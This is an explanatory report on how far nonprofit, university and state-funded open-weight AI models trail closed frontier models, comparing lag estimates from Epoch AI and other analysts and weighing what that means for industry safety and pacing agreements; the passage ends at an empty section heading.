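# Do noncommercial open AI models trail the frontier too far to matter for coordination?

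## Who builds open models without a commercial motive, and which agreements leave them out?

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China and Nvidia in the United States, publish most of the strongest open models. A smaller group of nonprofits, universities and state-funded institutes trains and publishes models without needing to sell anything.

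Since 2024 the largest AI companies have drawn up agreements on safer development, often with a government taking part, and since September 2026 some of their chief executives have also called for a slower pace. Almost no noncommercial developer has signed these agreements or joined these calls. Whether their absence matters depends on how good their models are and on what a given agreement is meant to prevent.

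### Open, fully open, frontier

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data (or the recipe for it), its code and its intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from successive stages of training. The weights let outsiders use and adapt the model, and the other materials let them retrace how the developer made it and, if they can afford the computing power, make it again. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) follows a strict version of this standard from an initiative called LLM360, under which developers release checkpoints from every training stage, the pre-training data, the logs, and all code for training, evaluation and infrastructure.

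Such claims are worth checking against what can be downloaded. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released its K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026, and CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that the release included the training data. A day after the release, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the licence was in order but the promised data was still missing. Xing's paper, from November, lists the pre-training data among the materials IFM has published.

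How open a model is tells readers little about who funded it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, scores openness by access to a model's weights, training data and method. OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2, led at launch with 89 points, and no model reached the full score. Nvidia, which makes its money from chips, got 67 for one of its Nemotron models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights and a permissive licence but shared little about their training data or method.

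The frontier is the best score that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. He is partly right, because companies use models internally before outsiders can test them, and different benchmarks rank models differently. Public scores at least let everyone compare models on the same basis, though they probably understate closed companies' lead.

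The other terms that recur in the argument are these.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time lag | The months between the date a closed model first reached a score and the date an open model reached it |
| Score gap | The difference in index points between the best closed and the best open model on one date |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks |
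| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite benchmark score whose versions are not comparable with one another |
| Training compute | The arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations) |
| Active parameters | The parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word); fewer than its total in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts |
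| Distillation | Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model |
| Capability ceiling | An agreed level of capability or training compute that participants promise not to exceed |
| Harm threshold | A fixed level of capability at which a model gives material help with a serious harm, wherever the frontier then stands |

Time lag and score gap can change independently. If the frontier rises 15 points a year and an open developer stays exactly twelve months behind, the gap is 15 points. If the frontier speeds up to 30 points a year and the developer still stays twelve months behind, the gap settles at 30 points.

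### Who pays and who decides

A noncommercial builder is a nonprofit, university, public laboratory or state-funded institute that trains and publishes models without depending on selling them.

Ai2, in Seattle, is the clearest example of a nonprofit that builds open models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and its stated principle, in *About us*, is "sharing everything we make". Its main backer is now a foundation that prefers applied AI to costly frontier research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, and several of its leading researchers have left for Microsoft. Ai2 still announced a week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026.

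Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus, a fully open model, with the national supercomputing centre. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a nonprofit funded by grants and donations. Researchers know it mainly for its open datasets and for small models designed to be studied.

Abu Dhabi has two state-funded builders. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, makes the Falcon models, including Falcon 180B in 2023. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence set up its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in May 2025, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). Both builders have something to gain from their models. CNA links the K2 Horizon launch to the Emirates' effort to become a global AI hub, and cloud companies such as AWS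 offer paid access to the models. But IFM does not appear to depend on that income to survive, which is the criterion in the definition.

Some developers sit near the line:

- SK Telecom's A.X K2 has the backing of the South Korean state. SK Telecom is nevertheless a listed company that chooses its own products and means to sell them, so the model counts as commercial work with a public subsidy.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a public research institute that publishes open-weight models. It counts as noncommercial, although most discussions of "Chinese open models" fold it in with the companies.
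- DeepSeek is the hardest to place. It grew out of a hedge fund whose profits paid for its early models, so on the question of money it once resembled a research institute with a rich patron. A private owner decides what it does, however, and it sells access to its models. It counts as commercial.
- G42, also in Abu Dhabi, has state investors and close ties to the government. It sells technology services and counts as commercial.

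These verdicts can expire. OpenAI was itself a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, with donors and no product.

### What an agreement would require of a builder that publishes everything

"Coordination" covers at least three promises that affect an open developer very differently: to limit pace or capability, to withhold model weights, and to follow safety practices such as testing.

The newest kind of limit is on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed, among other rules, a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself and has moved the start of pre-training for its next model from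 November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A capability ceiling would not constrain a trailing developer until its models came near the ceiling. To comply with a waiting period, however, an open developer would have to delay publication for the full 60 to 90 days, because once the weights are public, any laboratory can use them to develop a successor the same day. Compliance would be easier to check than at a closed company, because outsiders can use training logs and checkpoints to reconstruct what the developer did, but only after the fact.

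Withholding weights would conflict with these builders' central purpose. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open weights a public good as long as the models lack dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he worries that open models with those capabilities lack safeguards and that nobody can recall them after release. If a fully open developer withheld its weights but still published the data, the code and the pipelines that produced the data, a group with enough computing power could train a close equivalent. To prevent that, the developer would have to withhold those materials too, and the project would no longer be fully open.

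This promise also has the least support in the industry. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that more than two dozen companies signed it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that Anthropic was the only major frontier company that didn't.

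Safety practices are the easiest for an open developer to accept. It can test a model before release and invite outside evaluators, who need little special access if the data and checkpoints will be public. But it cannot do anything that requires control of the model after release, such as watching for misuse on other people's machines or withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. It therefore has to rely more on testing before release than a closed company does.

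Staff and auditors also cost money, and some drafters have deliberately exempted small developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework for legislation that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply to developers that train above 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. A developer with no revenue and a modest budget would be exempt however capable its model is. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability instead of compute, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. Anthropic thus seems to accept that the exemption is safe only for a time.

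### Who has signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the broadest of the agreements. Their signatories undertook to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. So they combine safety practices with a conditional promise of restraint, and set no speed. The original sixteen, by the country list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, were:

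- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and TII
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu.ai

The UK government's press release and the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) both confirm the two Emirati names. One of them, TII, is a state institute, though the press release counts it among the "AI tech companies". It is the only one of the sixteen original signatories that meets the definition of a noncommercial builder. Other organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last update of the list to 7 February 2025, three months before IFM existed.

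TII's signature may not bind it to much. TechRepublic gives the summit's definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this means a signatory has promised very little about models that trail the best ones. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the arrival of "the Falcon people" but complained that hardly anyone checks what companies' safety documents say or whether the companies follow them.

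The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has a shorter list of signatories, none of them a noncommercial builder. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the text as voluntary. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* gives a fuller account of its four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee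 of the board of directors. These are all safety practices, and none limits the pace of development or the release of weights. A university consortium would have to improvise a substitute for the board committee.

Amodei's plan has endorsements rather than signatures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps in September:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
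2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step of Amodei's plan involves an antitrust waiver, and the third has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk endorsed the call in general terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns the plan into principles for legislation, which Mynavi News reports would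 cover companies at or near the frontier. Of the available proposals, this plan comes closest to a real limit on pace, but its first two steps address companies unlike noncommercial builders. A government that joined the third step could presumably bind the institutes it funds, but that would depend on which governments joined.

### Too far behind to matter, or harder to ignore each year

One view is that the absence of noncommercial builders' signatures is harmless. Their budgets are small and their models weak by frontier standards, so an agreement among half a dozen companies covers nearly all the capability that matters. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds and the Seoul definition of frontier AI both make sense on this view.

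The opposing view is that the absence of noncommercial builders from agreements matters more each year. Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper, states have begun to fund builders on a scale that charities cannot match, and trailing models get closer to fixed harm thresholds. If a noncommercial builder runs 18 months behind closed models, its model will cross a threshold 18 months after theirs do, and the weights will then be public permanently. A pause at the frontier would bring the builder closer to the leaders each month, provided it can keep improving without them.

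That proviso may matter a lot. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they rely heavily on distilling American laboratories' models and copying their proven methods. The argument is about companies with large engineering teams and their own chips. It might apply more strongly to a nonprofit that builds on other people's models, or less strongly to one that makes its own data.

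The two views can both be right about different agreements. A builder three years behind doesn't matter in a race for first place but could still publish a model that gives real help to someone planning an attack. Deciding which view applies to an agreement requires measuring the lag and having some idea of whether it is growing. Most published estimates of the "open" gap are of limited use here because they track the best open-weight model from any developer, which is usually a company.

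## How far do the best open models trail the best closed ones?

Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about one month to ten months. The analysts looked at mostly the same models, so most of the spread comes from which benchmarks they used and which dates they compared. Epoch AI documents its method in the most detail, so its index is the easiest one to use to see how a lag is calculated.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

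No single benchmark covers the whole period, because current models get close to full marks on the tests of 2023 and evaluators rarely run the models of 2023 on today's tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch publishes a rescaled version as the ECI.

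Epoch estimates three things together from all the scores it has: the capability of each model (C), the difficulty of each benchmark (D) and the slope of each benchmark (α). Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model should score 50% when the two are equal, and the slope determines how fast scores climb around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%. This 10-point difference in ECI therefore corresponds to 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

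Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are poor measures of ability. It places models on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month, since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

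### A worked example

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 has these values for it and for three closed models:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |
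| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to reach that score was Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 153 days earlier, so the time lag is five months. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model when Kimi was released, scored 157.7, about six points higher.

At 14 points a year, six points is roughly five months of progress, so the two measures match here. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That widened the score gap to almost eight points but lengthened the lag by only three days.

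The intervals are wide enough that Kimi K2.6's lag could be anything from zero, if it scored at the top of its interval and beat every closed model then on the list, to more than eight months, if it scored at the bottom and fell short of GPT-5. This range probably overstates the uncertainty. All four intervals extend about three points down and eight points up, which suggests that the models share much of their error, and shared error cancels out in a comparison.

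Epoch's May analysis dealt with this by resampling. Its researchers drew sets of benchmark scores at random from the real set, refitted the index to each one and checked which model was ahead. Epoch has since moved to Bayesian estimation, which treats the two anchor models as exact.

### Epoch's averages, and what has happened since

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). At times there was no gap. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and closed models didn't regain the lead until OpenAI released o1-mini.

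Epoch counted an open model as level with a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, matched GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

The May 2026 estimate, by Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, used a similar rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted a closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resampled datasets. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

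The 5% rule is lenient toward open developers because an open model that loses 94 comparisons out of 100 still counts as having caught up. If the open model must have the higher score, Edwards and Emberson's average lag grows to six months. Six months is probably the better number for judging how capable open models are. The score gap supports it, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

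There is only thin evidence that the gap has widened slightly since October, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described. The newer estimate of four months lies well inside October's interval. The earlier estimate also averaged over almost three years and the later one over five months, and Epoch changed its procedure in between.

By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had published no newer estimate of the general lag. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its work on the subject, has only narrower estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. But Epoch's score tables can be used for a rough update. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 152.7 in a later Epoch table. That was 0.7 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old when GLM-5.2 came out.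 GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model in that table, had a re-estimated score of 161.3, between 8 and 9 points above GLM-5.2.

By mid-November 2026 the best score in the index had risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page on an older OpenAI model. That is a rise of about 12 points in five months, twice the usual pace. Some of it may come from re-estimation, because GPT-5.2's score rose from 153.8 to 155 with no change in the model. Moonshot and Zhipu have also released stronger models since June, so the May average may now be too high or too low.

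### Why other analysts get different numbers

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index to build a series of lags. The series includes each open-weight model that beat every earlier one, 23 out of 324. For each of them yaroslavvb finds the earliest closed model with the same score or higher and counts the months between the two releases. In the version from 17 June 2026 the lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

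GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where it matched the score of GPT-5.4 from March. It trailed by seven months on Epoch's ECI, where GPT-5.4 scores three and a half points higher than GLM-5.2. Both calculations are correct, but the indexes use different tests. Artificial Analysis uses a small set of current tests of economically useful tasks, on which GLM-5.2 does better, while Epoch pools many benchmarks of different ages.

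By yaroslavvb's method, the Artificial Analysis lag had fallen to about five weeks a month later, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, on 16 July. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives its score as 57, behind only Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. In August Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied Kimi K3 at 60 points, three behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3 had gained three points without improving, and GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol had gained two each, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index.

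The longest lags come from *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing so, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so each of those thresholds counts as a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements, the post estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

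*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that no fixed set of benchmarks works across several years. It splits the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), uses benchmarks typical of each, and measures how long open developers took to match the closed model that started the era. According to the analysis, a closed company jumps ahead with a new method, and rivals then work out the method and copy it, partly through distillation.

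DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they have only three eras to compare, and the result depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of an era. If GPT-5.2 is used for the agentic era, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

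The two analyses also disagree about how quickly DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview. According to the LessWrong post, it took 4.3 months on several thresholds, but the first version of R1 still scored 12 points below o1-preview on the SemiAnalysis composite.

| Source | Basis | Models from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, statistical ties count as catching up | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
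| Epoch AI | ECI, statistical ties count as catching up | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, open model must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
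| Cloutier and colleagues | Chosen benchmarks for the agentic era | April to June 2026 | 4.8–6 months |

Analysts also disagree about the trend. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and has shrunk since, while in the LessWrong post it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Two DeepSeek releases account for these turning points, V3 in the last week of December and R1 less than four weeks later. V3 wasn't a reasoning model, and it looks weak on the 2026 tests that yaroslavvb applies to models of every age. On the tests of its own time it nearly equalled GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on the SemiAnalysis composite. R1 was a reasoning model and matched a much newer closed one. The direction of the trend depends on which of the two releases it is measured from, so it would be unwise to base an argument about coordination on either trend.

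### Which objections hold up?

**Unreleased models.** Companies can hold a finished closed model for months, so release dates can understate how far open models trail. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also estimate that, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it took another 114 days to release Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index would be about five months if counted from mid-February, instead of five weeks from Fable 5's release. The five-month figure overstates the lag, because Moonshot also needed some time between training and release.

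Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not test it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the system handed about 8% of the tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which probably lowered the score. Nobody outside the closed-model companies can check how much public test results understate their lead.

Open developers sometimes delay releases too, as Zhipu did with the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. For an agreement about open weights, the lag lasts until people can download the weights, which may be later than the announcement.

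Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively than closed ones. The best numbers come from the LessWrong post, which found that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Kimi K3 is a milder case. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but it ranked below Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own composite.

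The private figure is also flawed, mostly in ways that inflate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, whose faulty setups can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI questions pass through closed companies' servers during testing. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks is therefore probably between the public and private figures. The lag on real work could be larger, since closed companies learn from many more business customers, but this is only speculation in the LessWrong post.

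The first model to pass a threshold tends to be one that scored above its true ability by luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early and so lengthens the measured lag. Luck should affect the ECI less because it combines many scores, but its values still change when Epoch refits it. Between the May table and the later one, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro gained 1.9. Each change is equivalent to about six weeks of frontier progress, so the data don't support quoting a lag to a tenth of a month.

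The lag depends on which model's release you count from. Kimi K2.6 was the first open model in Epoch's May table to pass GPT-5's score of 150, more than eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. That is how long open developers took to match the best closed model of August 2025. Kimi's lag in the worked example was five months, which is how old the best open model's abilities were in April 2026. This figure is smaller because the closed frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025, and Kimi scored just above its level in those months.

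People drafting an agreement mostly want to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until one does. An average of past lags includes only the levels that open models have already reached, so recent lags look shorter than they will turn out to be. The LessWrong post avoids this bias by assigning each lag to the open model's release date, so it measures only how long open models took to match earlier closed models.

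A single capability score can hide the fact that a model is close to the frontier in coding and far behind in something else. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, replaces the single scale with four, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models. The difference between skills matters more for an agreement about a particular danger than for a general comparison, because the general lag could be badly misleading about that danger.

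Six months is a reasonable estimate of how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones in mid-2026, though four or nine months would also be defensible. The gap may have changed since then, given how far the frontier has advanced.

### Companies built the leading open models

The open models behind these figures come from companies. Meta led in 2024 with Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen models were close behind. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have since taken the lead. The nearest exception is GLM-4.6, which Epoch credits to both Zhipu and Tsinghua University, though it credits later GLM models to Zhipu alone.

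This data includes little about noncommercial developers. Epoch's October 2025 table lists Ai2's OLMo 2 13B but gives no ECI score for it. Noncommercial models must trail by at least as much as open models overall, since the best open model from any developer is at least as good as the best noncommercial one. Their lag is therefore at least six months and could be several times as long.

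## How far behind are nonprofit and university models?

The main nonprofit and university models of 2025 came out about one to two and a half years after closed models of similar ability. The range is wide because few independent evaluators test these models, so most comparisons come from the models' builders. In reply to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said they prioritize frontier models and that their coverage of smaller ones is "spottier".

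Artificial Analysis also has no score for Ai2's strongest reasoning model on version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. Its page on the model, *Olmo 3.1 32B Thinkの知能、性能、料金の分析*, notes that no company offers the model through a public programming interface. Some websites still list scores from older versions of the index. LabIndex's *OLMo 3* gives the model 14 points, and Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* gives it 7.1 on what it calls the previous version. GPT-5.2 led with 51 points when version 4.0 launched, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, but it isn't clear that either of the lower scores comes from that version, so neither can be used to calculate a lag.

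The earliest large model in the series is BLOOM, released in July 2022. Hundreds of researchers built the 176-billion-parameter model together (BigScience Workshop, 2024), and the French government was among the funders (BigScience, 2022). InfoQ (2022) reported that BLOOM performed about as well as similar models in preliminary tests. The closed model nearest in size was OpenAI's GPT-3, then about two years old. But their similar size doesn't show that they were equally capable, and without scores on the same test, we don't know how far BLOOM lagged behind closed models.

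### OLMo 2 32B: eight months or two years

Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B on 13 March 2025. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) called the model the first fully open one to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, which implies a lag of about eight months.

But GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model, and larger closed models had probably reached its score earlier. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo 2 at Ai2, compared OLMo 2 with the original GPT-4 in Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by his comparison the lag was two years.

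Two years may overstate the gap, because closed developers took a long time to improve on GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Its level of ability was therefore still the frontier until about March 2024, twelve months before OLMo 2 32B was released. Lambert estimated that fully open models in general lag by 18 months, halfway between the two figures.

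| Closed model | Counting from | Lag of OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Its release, July 2024 | 8 months |
| GPT-4 | The end of its lead, about March 2024 | 12 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last version | Its release, January 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4 | Its release, March 2023 | 24 months |

The GPT-3.5 row overstates how long Ai2 took to catch up. Lambert later noticed that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, released in November 2024, had already passed the last version of GPT-3.5, which shortens the gap from 14 months to 10.

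The eight-month figure is also the least reliable. Ai2 took the OpenAI scores from one of its earlier reports and acknowledged that formatting problems had greatly lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on tests such as DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Some of OLMo 2's lead may therefore come from the test setup.

The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs* reported that two other open models, Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, also had higher average scores than OLMo 2 32B. Lambert found that Gemma 3, released one day before OLMo 2 32B, was very similar to it after pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text. But Gemma 3 scored far higher after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The Decoder also explained that Ai2's larger Tülu 3 405B doesn't count as fully open because Ai2 had no part in its pre-training.

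We can't infer much about reasoning from these lags. By the time Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B, the leading closed companies had moved on to models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released one, o1-preview, six months earlier. In Ai2's later tests, OLMo 2 32B solved 4.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. That score is too close to zero for us to estimate how many months behind the model was.

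### Olmo 3 against models of its own size

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares Olmo 3.1 32B Think with nine other open models, but no closed ones, on 16 benchmarks. The scores below are percentages, all from Ai2's own testing.

| Benchmark | OLMo 2 32B | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Qwen 3 32B |
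|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.2 | 36.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 10.6 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.4 | 26.0 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

In nine months, Ai2's models went from solving almost no AIME problems to solving most of them. Their knowledge improved more slowly, as one would expect since their size stayed the same.

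Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most useful comparison because it has the same number of parameters. Olmo 3.1 scored higher on seven of the 16 benchmarks and lower on nine, so the two were nearly level. Alibaba had released Qwen 3 seven to eight months earlier, in April 2025. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* notes that Olmo 3 reached this level with about a sixth as many training tokens.

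Qwen 3 can also help estimate how far Olmo 3.1 trailed the closed models. Olmo 3.1 came seven and a half months after Qwen 3, and Epoch found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months in 2025, for a total of 11 months. The true lag was probably longer, because Qwen 3 32B was a mid-sized model, not the best open model of its day. A year to a year and a half seems plausible, but this estimate relies on another estimate.

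Ai2's own scores for Olmo 3.1 appear accurate. Opper lists independent results of 77% on AIME 2025, 66% on IFBench and 59% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's hardest questions. All three are within about two points of what Ai2 reported.

Opper also lists scores of zero on Terminal-Bench Hard (which tests command-line tasks), a simulated customer-service test, and a test of reasoning over long documents. The long-document score may only mean that the documents didn't fit, since Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens. The other two are consistent with Ai2 having trained the model mainly to solve self-contained problems. Most tests in the current Artificial Analysis index involve agents working through long tasks, so Olmo 3.1 would presumably score very low on the index despite doing well in mathematics.

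### Apertus, Marin and the releases of 2026

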